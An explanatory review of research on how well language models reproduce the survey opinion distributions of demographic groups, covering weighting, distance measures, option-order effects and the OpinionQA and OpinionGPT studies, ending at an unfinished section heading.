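# How well language models reproduce the opinions of demographic groups, including poorly represented ones

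## Opinion distributions and how they are compared

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers now ask them questions from public opinion polls. Some want to find out whose views a model's answers resemble. Others hope to use models as a cheap substitute for respondents, either to try out a questionnaire before fieldwork or to estimate the views of people whom surveys reach poorly. For both purposes, researchers ask the model a question that people have already answered in a survey, then measure how much its answers differ from those of each demographic group.

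Telling the model which group to answer for, or training it further on that group's writing, usually shrinks the distance between its answers and the group's, though unevenly. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that Middle Eastern respondents and older people were among the less well represented even after these methods were used. They suggested that the training text might contain too little from these groups. Whether that explanation holds depends partly on what the scores measure.

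The basic object of comparison is the marginal opinion distribution, which is the share of a group choosing each answer to one question. For example, 40 per cent of a group might call religion very important in their lives, 30 per cent rather important, 20 per cent not very important and 10 per cent not at all important. The distribution is called "marginal" because it disregards each person's answers to other questions. Two populations can therefore have identical marginal distributions on taxes and on immigration even if people's views on the two issues are closely related in one population and unrelated in the other.

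### The human side: weights and sampling error

Raw survey counts rarely give this distribution directly, because the people who answered differ from the people the survey is about. *Weights of survey data*, a guide from the Consortium of European Social Science Data Archives (CESSDA), gives the example of a sample with 66 per cent men where the population has 48 per cent. To correct this, the analyst counts each man as 0.48/0.66 = 0.73 of a respondent and each woman as 0.52/0.34 = 1.53. If 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women agree with a statement, agreement is 53 per cent in the raw count and just under 50 per cent after weighting.

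In general, the share of group *s* giving answer *r* to question *q* is

$$P_s(r\mid q)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i=r\}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the sums run over the members of the group who answered, $x_i$ is a person's answer, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the answer is *r* and 0 otherwise. These weighted shares are the survey ground truth, the standard against which researchers score a model.

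Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes how Pew weights the American panel whose questions are used in several studies of language models. Each member starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew adjusts the weights until the panel matches outside benchmarks on age, education, race, party, religion, internet use and other characteristics, then repeats the adjustment for the members who completed a given survey. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights so that a few people cannot dominate a result. The weights have to correct for a lot of nonresponse, since the cumulative response rate is 3 per cent after refusals and dropouts at every stage.

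Weighting does not remove sampling error. Pew's survey of August 2026 had 5,166 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. For the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, the margin was 7.5 points, so a model could miss that group's published figure by several points and still match the group's true opinions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected squared error with *n* random respondents, summed over the options, as $\sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k)/n$, where $\theta_k$ is the true share choosing option *k*. On a question that splits 60/40, the typical error in each option's share is 4.9 points with 100 respondents and half that with 400.

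Averaging over many questions does not remove this noise from a distance score. Distances cannot be negative, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel, and the noise makes the model's error look larger, most of all for the smallest groups. Bang and colleagues subtract the expected noise when they score subgroups. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) compare models with the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey, in 59 countries. They count every respondent equally and include subgroups of as few as eleven people. In a group of eleven, the typical error on a question that splits 60/40 is about 15 percentage points.

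National samples tend to be similar in size even though populations differ, so researchers who pool Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon into one group must decide whether each Egyptian respondent should count for more. CESSDA advises adding population weights whenever an analysis combines countries. Weights within a country may matter less. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* that applying them to six WVS questions changed the measured differences between six countries by under 1 per cent.

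### Getting a distribution out of a model

Before a language model writes each token (a piece of text such as a word or a single letter), it computes a probability for every possible next token. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the model's opinion distribution directly from these probabilities in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the study of American opinion from which much of this work takes its methods. They labelled the answer options A, B, C and so on, ended the prompt where the answer should begin, and recorded the probability of each letter. They excluded everything else, including refusals, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the distribution is 60/20/12/8 per cent.

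This method needs only one run of the model per question, which is why Jian and colleagues could use it for 2,420 subgroups. It also needs token probabilities that outsiders often can't get, because most providers reveal them only for the top few tokens, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions (2026)*. Answers longer than one token require more runs. The same paper estimates that a distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900 runs.

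Repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers, works with any model. Williams and colleagues drew 500 answers to each of 193 questions from each of 21 model set-ups, about two million in all, and discarded those that matched no option. Even with 500 draws, the typical error on a question that splits 60/40 is about 2 percentage points. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that makes probable answers more probable when it is below 1 and evens out the probabilities when it is above 1. Williams and colleagues used 0.9, which turns an 80/20 split between two one-token answers into roughly 82/18.

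In one variant, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) let the model reply in its own words, as in an interview, and had a second model sort the replies into the survey's categories. In another, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked the model for thirty answers in a row within a single reply, which takes little compute but gives a coarse estimate of the distribution.

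In direct estimation, researchers ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option, instead of asking it to answer as a member of the group. Bang and colleagues use this method for most of their sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Meister and colleagues found that the three methods can give different distributions for the same model and group. They also test different things. A good estimate is evidence that the model has information about a group, but its answers may still have the wrong spread when it plays one member after another.

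Any of these methods can be used with an unsteered baseline, where the model answers with no group named, or with a steered model. Persona prompting steers the model with an instruction. Williams and colleagues told the model to answer as, for example, "a person born and raised in a Middle Eastern country". Demographic fine-tuning steers the model by training it further on text that members of the group wrote.

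### Measuring the distance

Most survey answers come in an order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all", and a good measure should respect it. Wasserstein distance does. It treats a distribution as a pile of probability on each option and asks for the least work, probability times steps moved, that turns one set of piles into the other. With options numbered 1 to *N*, and $F(k)$ standing for the share choosing option *k* or lower, the normalised version is

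$$d_W(P_m,P_s)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_m(k)-F_s(k)\right|$$

where *m* marks the model and *s* the survey. Dividing by $N-1$, the longest possible move, keeps the result between 0 and 1 whether a question has four options or ten.

Total variation distance ignores order and gives the share of probability that has to move at all:

$$d_{TV}(P_m,P_s)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_r\left|P_m(r)-P_s(r)\right|$$

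Total variation distance suits questions whose answers have no order, such as a choice among political priorities. It can mislead on ordered questions. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a survey in which everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as possible, but total variation gives both the maximum distance of 1. On a four-point scale, normalised Wasserstein distance gives them 0.33 and 1. However, it assumes that all steps are equally long, so moving from "very" to "rather" important counts as much as moving from "not very" to "not at all" important.

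Williams and colleagues use Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation distance for the 18 unordered ones, then average over all questions to get a dissimilarity score, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the distance from 1, so higher is better. Meister and colleagues use total variation distance throughout. Scores from the three studies cannot be compared directly, because on an *N*-option question the normalised Wasserstein distance can lie anywhere between the total variation distance divided by $N-1$ and the total variation distance itself.

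Neither distance says whether a model's answers are too uniform or too scattered. For that, researchers compare response variance, which Williams and colleagues also normalise:

$$V(P)=\frac{\sum_r P(r)\,(r-\mu)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean answer. The value is 0 when every answer is the same and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the answers are at each end of the scale.

The question about religion shows how the measures behave. The humans split 40/30/20/10, which gives a mean of 2.0.

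| Answers (per cent choosing options 1/2/3/4) | Mean | Normalised variance | Normalised Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: 40/30/20/10 | 2.0 | 0.111 | – | – |
| Model that always picks option 2: 0/100/0/0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.7 |
| Steered model: 20/50/20/10 | 2.2 | 0.084 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Blind even spread: 25/25/25/25 | 2.5 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.2 |

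The model that always picks option 2 has exactly the human mean, so comparing averages would show no error. The cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for humans and 0, 1 and 1 for the model. The absolute differences add up to 0.8, and dividing by 3 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.267. The steered model has a worse mean but a far better distribution. Its only error is that a fifth of its answers are one option too high, which gives a distance of 0.2/3 = 0.067. Total variation is the same for the steered model and an even spread that uses no information about the group, but their Wasserstein distances differ.

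A model that always gives the same answer can score no better than 0.267 here. Its distance from the human distribution is the average number of steps between its answer and the human answers, divided by three. This gives 0.333 for option 1, 0.267 for option 2, 0.400 for option 3 and 0.667 for option 4. The lowest distance always comes from choosing the group's median answer, and its size depends on how much the group disagrees. If the humans had answered 5/90/5/0, a model that always chose option 2 would have scored 0.033. So when a model suffers modal collapse, giving one answer every time where real people differ, part of the difference in error between two groups may reflect only how much the members of each group agree, rather than a lack of training data.

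### Improvement, remaining error and the gap between groups

The claim that steering "works" for poorly represented groups runs together separate questions. Whether steering reduces a group's error is a matter of comparing that group with its own unsteered baseline. How large the remaining error is depends on the steered score alone, and that score needs a yardstick from the same questions. A blind even spread had an average total variation distance of 0.271 on the economic questions of Grief-Albert and colleagues and 0.363 on the question sets of Meister and colleagues, so a score of 0.3 would be worse than guessing in one study and better in the other. Whether the gap between groups narrows is a question about at least two groups, before and after. Some invented dissimilarity scores show how the answers come apart:

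| | Unsteered | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Group B | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Group C | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Worst minus best | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Method X reduces error for every group, and by the largest amount for group C, but the groups' ranking doesn't change and C still has the highest error. Whether the gap between C and A narrows depends on the measure. The difference in error falls from 0.12 to 0.10, but the ratio of C's error to A's rises from 1.60 to 1.63. Method Y nearly closes the gap, partly by increasing A's error.

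Real models show similar tensions. Jian and colleagues score accuracy as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also ignores the order of answers, and measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the country accuracies divided by their mean. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate of their nine models, at 0.739, with an unevenness of 0.0486. ChatGLM3-6B was less accurate but the most even, at 0.0286. Adding the same subgroup's answers to related survey questions to GLM-4-9B's prompt cut its unevenness to 0.0255, more than higher average accuracy alone could have done. Asking in the local language was less reliable. In four of eight models, the gains were concentrated in particular language communities and the disadvantage shifted elsewhere. Dividing by mean accuracy makes the gaps between countries look small. GLM-4-9B's 0.0486 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.036, which is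 14 per cent of its average error.

A method can lower its error by erasing real differences in opinion between groups. Chae and colleagues measured how much of the real divergence between countries survives in simulated answers. Detailed artificial life profiles gave the lowest Jensen–Shannon error in six of eight tests but kept only 14 to 59 per cent of the divergence. The profiles' traits did not depend on the country, which may explain part of the loss. Prompts that only named the country produced 184 to 501 per cent of the real divergence. Distance scores change little in response to such distortions. When Chae and colleagues moved each country's real WVS answers a fifth of the way towards the common average, 38 per cent of the divergence disappeared, but the distance score worsened by only half a per cent of a typical model's error.

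## OpinionQA: sixty American groups and people over 65

In a 2023 study, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a test for language models, from 15 surveys of Pew's American panel run between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, religion, race and family life. For each question, they computed the weighted answers of the whole panel and of 60 groups. Each group is defined by a single characteristic, such as age, income, party or marital status, so the data cover people over 65 and widowed people, but not widowed people over 65.

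The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict text from the internet. The other five had further training on human feedback, in which people write or rate example replies. Newer models replaced all nine long ago, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would answer. Other researchers still use the questions and scoring method and cite the findings about older people.

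Scores are one minus the average normalised Wasserstein distance, so 1 is a perfect match. No unsteered model could score 1 with every group, because the groups disagree with each other.

### Default answers

When the prompt named no group, every model's answers were further from the American public's than those of any of the 60 groups were. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

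Human feedback did not improve the models' match with these groups. The newest model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 with liberals, its best-matched group. This was lower than the 0.752 that OpenAI's largest base model, davinci, scored with Orthodox Christians, its worst-matched group. Santurkar and colleagues are often cited for finding that OpenAI's feedback-trained models shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. Those groups rose in the ranking because the match with other groups fell further. Davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661. Education and income show the same pattern. AI21's feedback-trained model, j1-grande-v2-beta, still behaved much like a base model.

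Modal collapse accounts for part of the drop. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, which matches the majority view among Democrats but is far more uniform than their actual opinions. The group a model most resembled also changed with the topic. Across 23 topics, a model's closest group on a topic was also its closest group overall only 39 to 62 per cent of the time, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

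### How low the scores for older people were

Santurkar and colleagues noted that people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent worshippers had low scores in all nine models. The table gives the scores by age. The last two columns show how far the oldest group's score fell below that of the best-matched age group, first with the answer options in Pew's order and then in random order.

| Model | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap, Pew's order | Gap, shuffled |
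|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (base) | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| j1-jumbo (base) | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| ada (base) | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| davinci (base) | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
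| text-davinci-001 | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.752 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.004 | 0.017 |

In Pew's order, the oldest group had the lowest score in seven models, tied for lowest in text-ada-001, and scored above people aged 50 to 64 in text-davinci-003, so "all nine models" is a slight overstatement. Widowed people were lowest or tied for lowest among the marital groups in eight of the nine models. The claim about frequent worshippers is weaker. In all four base models, people who never attend services scored slightly lower than people who attend more than once a week. The most frequent worshippers scored lowest only in the feedback-trained models.

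The differences are small. The largest age gap in Pew's order is 0.029, equivalent to moving about nine in every hundred answers to a four-option question by one option. The choice of model matters much more, since the score for people over 65 ranges from 0.800 with ada to 0.698 with text-davinci-003. The age gap looks larger as a share of the error, because ada's distance from people over 65 is 0.200, 16 per cent more than its distance from people under 30.

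With ada, liberals (0.798), Hindus (0.789) and atheists (0.784) all scored lower than people over 65. Sampling noise may have lowered the score for Hindus, who are few in the panel, but it is less likely to explain the score for liberals. All four base models show the age gap, so it cannot come only from a shortage of older crowdworkers giving feedback, the explanation Santurkar and colleagues suggest.

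### The steering test

For the steering test, Santurkar and colleagues used 500 highly contentious questions and 22 groups. They named the group in one of three ways: as an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to answer like a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever prompt came closest to the group's real answers:

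$$S_m(s)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{c}\left[1-d_W\big(P_{m,c}(\cdot\mid q),\,P_s(\cdot\mid q)\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ runs over the three prompts and $Q$ is the set of questions. Nobody can pick the best prompt without having the survey's answers, so the result is an upper limit on what a user could achieve. Taking the best of three also favours steering over the unsteered baseline, which had only one attempt per question. Suppose that on each question, distances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 are randomly assigned to the three prompts. Each prompt then averages 0.20, but the best-of-three rule gives 0.10, even if naming the group had no effect.

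Steering generally brought every model except ada closer to the opinions of the target group. In most cases the gain was similar for every group, so the disparities between groups remained. After steering, davinci scored 0.877 with people who had not finished high school and 0.807 with atheists. The model text-davinci-002 had the narrowest range, from 0.795 with Muslims to 0.828 with Asian Americans.

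Some of the gain from steering may have nothing to do with the groups, because a clearer cue about the task can considerably raise a base model's score. In a separate check on the same 500 questions, the researchers named no group and added one sentence asking the model to read the question carefully and select one option. Davinci's score with people over 65 rose from 0.771 to 0.819, an increase almost twice the gap between the oldest and youngest groups. Adding a sample question with its answer filled in, much as one of the steering prompts does, raised it to 0.825. The extra sentence added only 0.009 for text-davinci-002, so steering probably accounts for more of that model's gain.

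The 22 groups cover region, education, sex, ideology, income, party, race and religion. They include no age group, as *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) also points out, and no widowed people or frequent worshippers. Santurkar and colleagues write that steering resolved none of the representativeness problems they had found, but they never tried it on the three groups they had singled out, so their study doesn't show whether steering works for older people.

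### Option order and even answers

A more basic objection is that the scores may barely measure opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) made this case in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and varied the order of the answer options.

One of the questions is whether a person has given birth in the past year. In one illustration, a model gives option A ("Yes") a probability of 0.82 and option B ("No") 0.11, which rescales to 88 per cent "Yes". With the options swapped, A ("No") gets 0.80 and B ("Yes") gets 0.15, so "Yes" falls to 16 per cent. The model mostly chooses A in both orders. The average over the two orders is 52 per cent "Yes", although most people answer "No".

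Every model substantially favoured or avoided the letter A. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead. This fits their guess that the models were picking letters that often begin English sentences.

To correct for order, they averaged each model's answers over the possible orders and measured how spread out the result was, using normalised entropy:

$$H(P)=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{r}P(r)\log P(r)$$

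This measure is 0 when all the probability is on one of the $N$ options and 1 when it is spread evenly. After correction, base models of every size scored about 1 on every question. Models with further training varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the answers of the US population or any state. GPT-4 matched the human data best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

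If a model spreads its answers evenly across the options, its score with a group depends only on how that group's answers are distributed. In the earlier religion example, the group's answers split 40/30/20/10, which is 0.167 from an even spread, so the model scores 0.833. If a more united group splits 60/25/10/5, the distance is 0.300 and the same model scores 0.700. The model appears to represent the divided group better, even though its answers contain no information about either group.

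Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in the Pew data too, the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better models appeared to represent it. People over 65 had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers of any marital group. People with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers within their categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had found these same groups closest to the base models.

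The refusal rates in the original study support the same conclusion. Real respondents declined to answer about 1.5 per cent of the time, but the four base models put 13 to 21 per cent of their probability on "Refused". An even spread across four ordinary options and "Refused" would put 20 per cent on "Refused".

### Which findings survive

The general mismatch between models and the American public remains. If anything, it looks worse, because when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran models on the Pew questions, the models' responses were closer to an even spread across the answer options than to the responses of any of the 60 groups.

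People over 65 also had the lowest score in all nine models when Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with each question's options in one random order. But shuffling once does not answer the objection. A model that always picks A would then give a random answer to each question, and its average distance would be 0.417 from the divided group above and 0.442 from the united one. It would still score worse on the group whose members agree with each other. The age gap is therefore weak evidence that models lack information about older people, since a method that used no information would also fit them worst.

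There is stronger evidence that OpenAI's feedback-trained models tilt towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. Low-income respondents have the most even answers of the income groups, so a model that spread its answers evenly would fit them best. Yet text-davinci-003 fitted them worst, both with the answer options in Pew's order and with them shuffled. Shuffling also slightly widened the political gap, with scores of 0.639 for very conservative people and 0.708 for liberals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and letter preferences could have produced the tilt, but they did not rerun OpenAI's models on the Pew questions because of the cost. A preference for certain letters would be unlikely to produce a consistent political lean across 1,498 shuffled questions, though averaging over every order would be a stronger test.

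The steering result is harder to judge because the Pew rerun used prompts that didn't name a group. Steered davinci still scored higher with people earning under $30,000 (0.873) than with those earning over $100,000 (0.841), as it would if its answers had stayed close to evenly spread across the answer choices.

### Later tests on OpinionQA and similar questions

Small models, at least, are still sensitive to the form of the question. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 158 gender-related OpinionQA questions, using multiple choice, agreement scales and free text. They also rotated the multiple-choice options. Across these questions and a separate bias test, the format changed the results enough to reverse some rankings.

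Naming a group can also have almost no effect. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, used Pew data to test Mistral-7B with identities that combined two traits, such as an age range and a party. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports almost no significant steering effects on OpinionQA for reward models, which score other models' replies during training.

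Other models' answers vary too little, the opposite fault to an even spread. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found this in models answering opinion polls, along with a strong bias on each topic that changed at random from one topic to the next. If so, the group a model seems to favour depends partly on which topics the survey covers.

Results depend heavily on how researchers ask for the distribution. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two methods on 84 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. When GPT-4o-mini answered as one person at a time, its answers varied far too little. When it estimated the distribution directly, its estimates varied too much on average, but the average error in standard deviation was only a tenth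 as large. The direct estimates were also closer to the human distribution in 77 per cent of 1,680 comparisons. The study compared groups by race, gender and ideology, but not by age.

The clearest evidence that better models have moved beyond an even spread comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, and scored them by how much closer they came to the human answers than an even spread does:

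$$100\left(1-\frac{d_{TV}(\text{humans},\text{model})}{d_{TV}(\text{humans},\text{even spread})}\right)$$

In practice the denominator is an average over each dataset. A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, which means its error was about two-fifths lower than that of an even spread. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. The best base model scored 15.9. Hu and colleagues used direct estimation for the models with further training and token probabilities for the base models, so the method accounts for some of the gap between the two kinds of model. Newer models have since outscored all of these, but the result already limits the objection, because the best models' answers did carry information about people's opinions. Performance was weakest with religious and ideological groups.

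Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, steered a model towards age groups, which the original study had not done. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 498 of the contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of each demographic group, then tested whether its answers could have come from the same distribution as the group's. For every group, the test rejected a shared distribution on at least three-quarters of the questions. Rejection rates were relatively high for people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

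People over 65 have the least evenly spread answers of the four age groups, so an even spread cannot explain their poor fit. The distance between GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and people's grew as people disagreed more, as it does under modal collapse. That should favour groups whose members agree, so the poor fit for people over 65 could be a sign that the model favours the wrong answers for them. But the rejection rate also depends on sample size, because a larger sample reveals smaller differences, so it is a poor way to rank groups of different sizes. Hong and colleagues also compared the steered answers with the survey but not with an unsteered baseline, so the test cannot show whether steering brought the model closer to older people. In *SocioBench* (2025), which covers models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the differences in accuracy between age ranges were small compared with the spread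 around each figure.

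## OpinionGPT: ten groups in the World Values Survey

Williams and colleagues steered one small model in two ways towards ten groups, including older people and people from the Middle East. They compared the results with the unsteered model and with the World Values Survey. This comparison can show whether steering brings a model closer to older people's opinions, which neither of the steering tests on OpinionQA could do.

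### Three versions of one model

The model is Phi-3 Mini, which Microsoft released in 2024. It has fewer than four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The unsteered baseline and the persona-prompted version both use the model as released, so the persona-prompted answers depend on what it had already learned about each group.

The third version, OpinionGPT, was trained further on text from each group. Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik built it in 2024 to make the biases of different groups visible, and Akbik also worked on the new study. The text comes from Reddit forums where users ask questions of one group, such as r/AskAGerman, r/AskMiddleEast and r/AskOldPeople, with 11,000 to 20,000 samples per group.

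Retraining the whole model for every group would have been expensive. OpinionGPT instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has *d* rows and *r* columns, $A$ has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns and an *r* of 8, training sets 48,000 numbers instead of nine million. Each group has its own adapter. All the adapters start from the same model, but nothing in their training compares one group with another.

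Williams and colleagues used 193 of the 259 questions in the survey's seventh wave, leaving out those that applied to a single country or depended on another question. This removed 17 of the 36 questions on political interest and participation and all six on postmaterialism, which ask people to rank national goals such as keeping order or protecting free speech. The largest remaining topic is trust and membership of organisations, with 31 questions, while economic values have six. Since every question counts equally, a model's average score depends about five times as much on trust and membership as on economic values.

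All three versions got the same basic prompt, which told the model it was taking part in a survey on personal values and asked it to copy one answer from a list. Each version gave 500 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9. The researchers asked each question separately, without showing the model its earlier answers. For the personas, they added a description such as "a person aged over 45" and asked for "the responses that someone from this demographic is likely to give".

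The instruction to give likely answers may have affected the results. The most likely answer from a member of a group is the group's most common answer. If 60 per cent of a group agree with a statement, a model that follows the instruction literally will agree in all 500 of its answers. All ten personas had the same instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of asking for likely answers.

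The sample answer in the paper's printed prompt also reads "4: Agree strongly", although the sample question lists option 4 as "Strongly disagree". All three versions had the same error, so it gives none of them an obvious advantage. But a sample answer that starts with 4 could nudge a model towards later options, which Phi-3 Mini did favour. Reversing the order of the options moved its average answer by about a fifth of the scale. To offset this, the researchers reversed the order for half of the samples and converted those answers back.

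### Who belongs to each group

The ten groups had to match OpinionGPT's existing adapters. An eleventh adapter, for teenagers, dropped out because the survey has no respondents under 18.

| Group | Matching survey respondents | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Placed themselves at 1 to 3 on a left–right scale from 1 to 10 | Progressive or left-wing view of the world |
| Conservatives | Placed themselves at 8 to 10 on the same scale | Conservative or right-wing view of the world |
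| Germans | Born in Germany | Born and raised in Germany |
| Americans | Born in the United States | Born and raised in the United States |
| Latin Americans | Born in one of 13 countries and territories, from Argentina to Venezuela | Born and raised in a Latin American country |
| Middle Easterners | Born in Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon or Turkey | Born and raised in a Middle Eastern country |
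| Men | Male | Identifies as male |
| Women | Female | Identifies as female |
| People over 30 | Over 30 and born after 1980 | Aged between 30 and 45 |
| Old people | Born in or before 1980 | Aged over 45 |

The cut-off for "old people", a birth year of 1980, comes from the rules of r/AskOldPeople. Most of the survey's interviews took place between 2017 and 2020, so the group starts with people in their late thirties. Santurkar and colleagues' oldest group started at 65, so a poor fit in one study does not confirm a poor fit in the other. A model could match 70-year-olds well and still do badly here because it matched 50-year-olds poorly.

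The personas fit people's ages in 2026 better than their ages when they were surveyed. A respondent who was 42 in 2018 counts as old in the survey data, but matches the persona for people over 30. This mismatch affects only persona prompting, because OpinionGPT's prompt doesn't describe the group.

The "Middle Easterners" group covers speakers of Arabic, Persian, Turkish and Greek. The forum that supplied the training text also covers North Africa, but Egypt is the only North African country in the survey group. Williams and colleagues do not mention weighting countries by population. Without weighting, Cyprus, with about a million people, can count for almost as much as Egypt, with more than a hundred million, so the pooled answers may not describe the region's population or any one of its countries.

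All the groups except the four geographic ones are worldwide. The survey's older respondents live in dozens of countries, but the older people on Reddit write mostly in English. If OpinionGPT fits older respondents badly, the reason could be where they live as well as their age. The political groups have a similar problem. Williams and colleagues note that r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives may reflect American politics, while the survey asks people everywhere to place themselves between left and right.

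### How close the answers came

OpinionGPT had lower dissimilarity than the unsteered model for all ten groups. Persona prompting lowered dissimilarity for every group except liberals. OpinionGPT lowered it more than persona prompting did for eight of the ten groups. Averaged over the four kinds of group (politics, place, gender and age), dissimilarity was 0.198 for OpinionGPT and 0.219 for persona prompting.

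Both methods still have large errors. On a question with a ten-point scale, a distance of 0.198 means that the model's answers would have to move by an average of 1.8 points to match the survey, and 0.219 means 2.0 points. Training adapters is therefore better than writing a one-sentence description by about a fifth of a point. This advantage does not depend on mixing two distance measures, since leaving out the 18 questions with unordered answers changed the groups' scores by only about 0.01.

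Changing the temperature made a difference of similar size:

| Temperature | Dissimilarity: OpinionGPT | Dissimilarity: personas | Variance: OpinionGPT | Variance: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.104 | 0.068 |
| 0.7 | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.106 | 0.070 |
| 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 1.0 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.112 | 0.078 |

OpinionGPT came closer to the survey than the personas did at every temperature, but the personas at 1.0 did about as well as OpinionGPT at 0.7. Both methods improved steadily as the temperature rose, even though a higher temperature only scatters the answers more widely and gives a model no new information about Germans or older people. The researchers stopped at 0.9 because higher settings also produced more invalid answers, which they discarded.

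However, more variance alone doesn't improve the score. OpinionGPT's answers at 0.6 had a third more variance than the personas' answers at 1.0 but were further from the survey.

Williams and colleagues write that groups "such as" Middle Eastern and older respondents are less well represented, but they do not say by how much. Their chart shows scores for individual groups without printing the values. The wording of the paper's first version makes clear that the remark about these groups, like the suggestion of limited training data, refers to OpinionGPT. The researchers do not discuss whether fine-tuning narrowed the gap between these groups and the others.

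The improvement is hard to interpret, partly because there is no score for answers spread evenly across the options. In tests by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, small models' answers often resembled such a spread. Without that score for these 193 questions, we can't tell whether 0.198 is better than guessing.

The other missing comparison is between each adapter and the nine groups it wasn't trained to represent. If training on any Reddit forum makes Phi-3 Mini's answers more varied, the German adapter would bring the model closer to Middle Eastern respondents too, and the Middle Eastern adapter's improvement would be poor evidence that it had learned anything about the Middle East. Scoring all ten adapters against all ten groups would test this, and would require 100 comparisons instead of ten but no new answers from the model.

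### Opposite errors in spread

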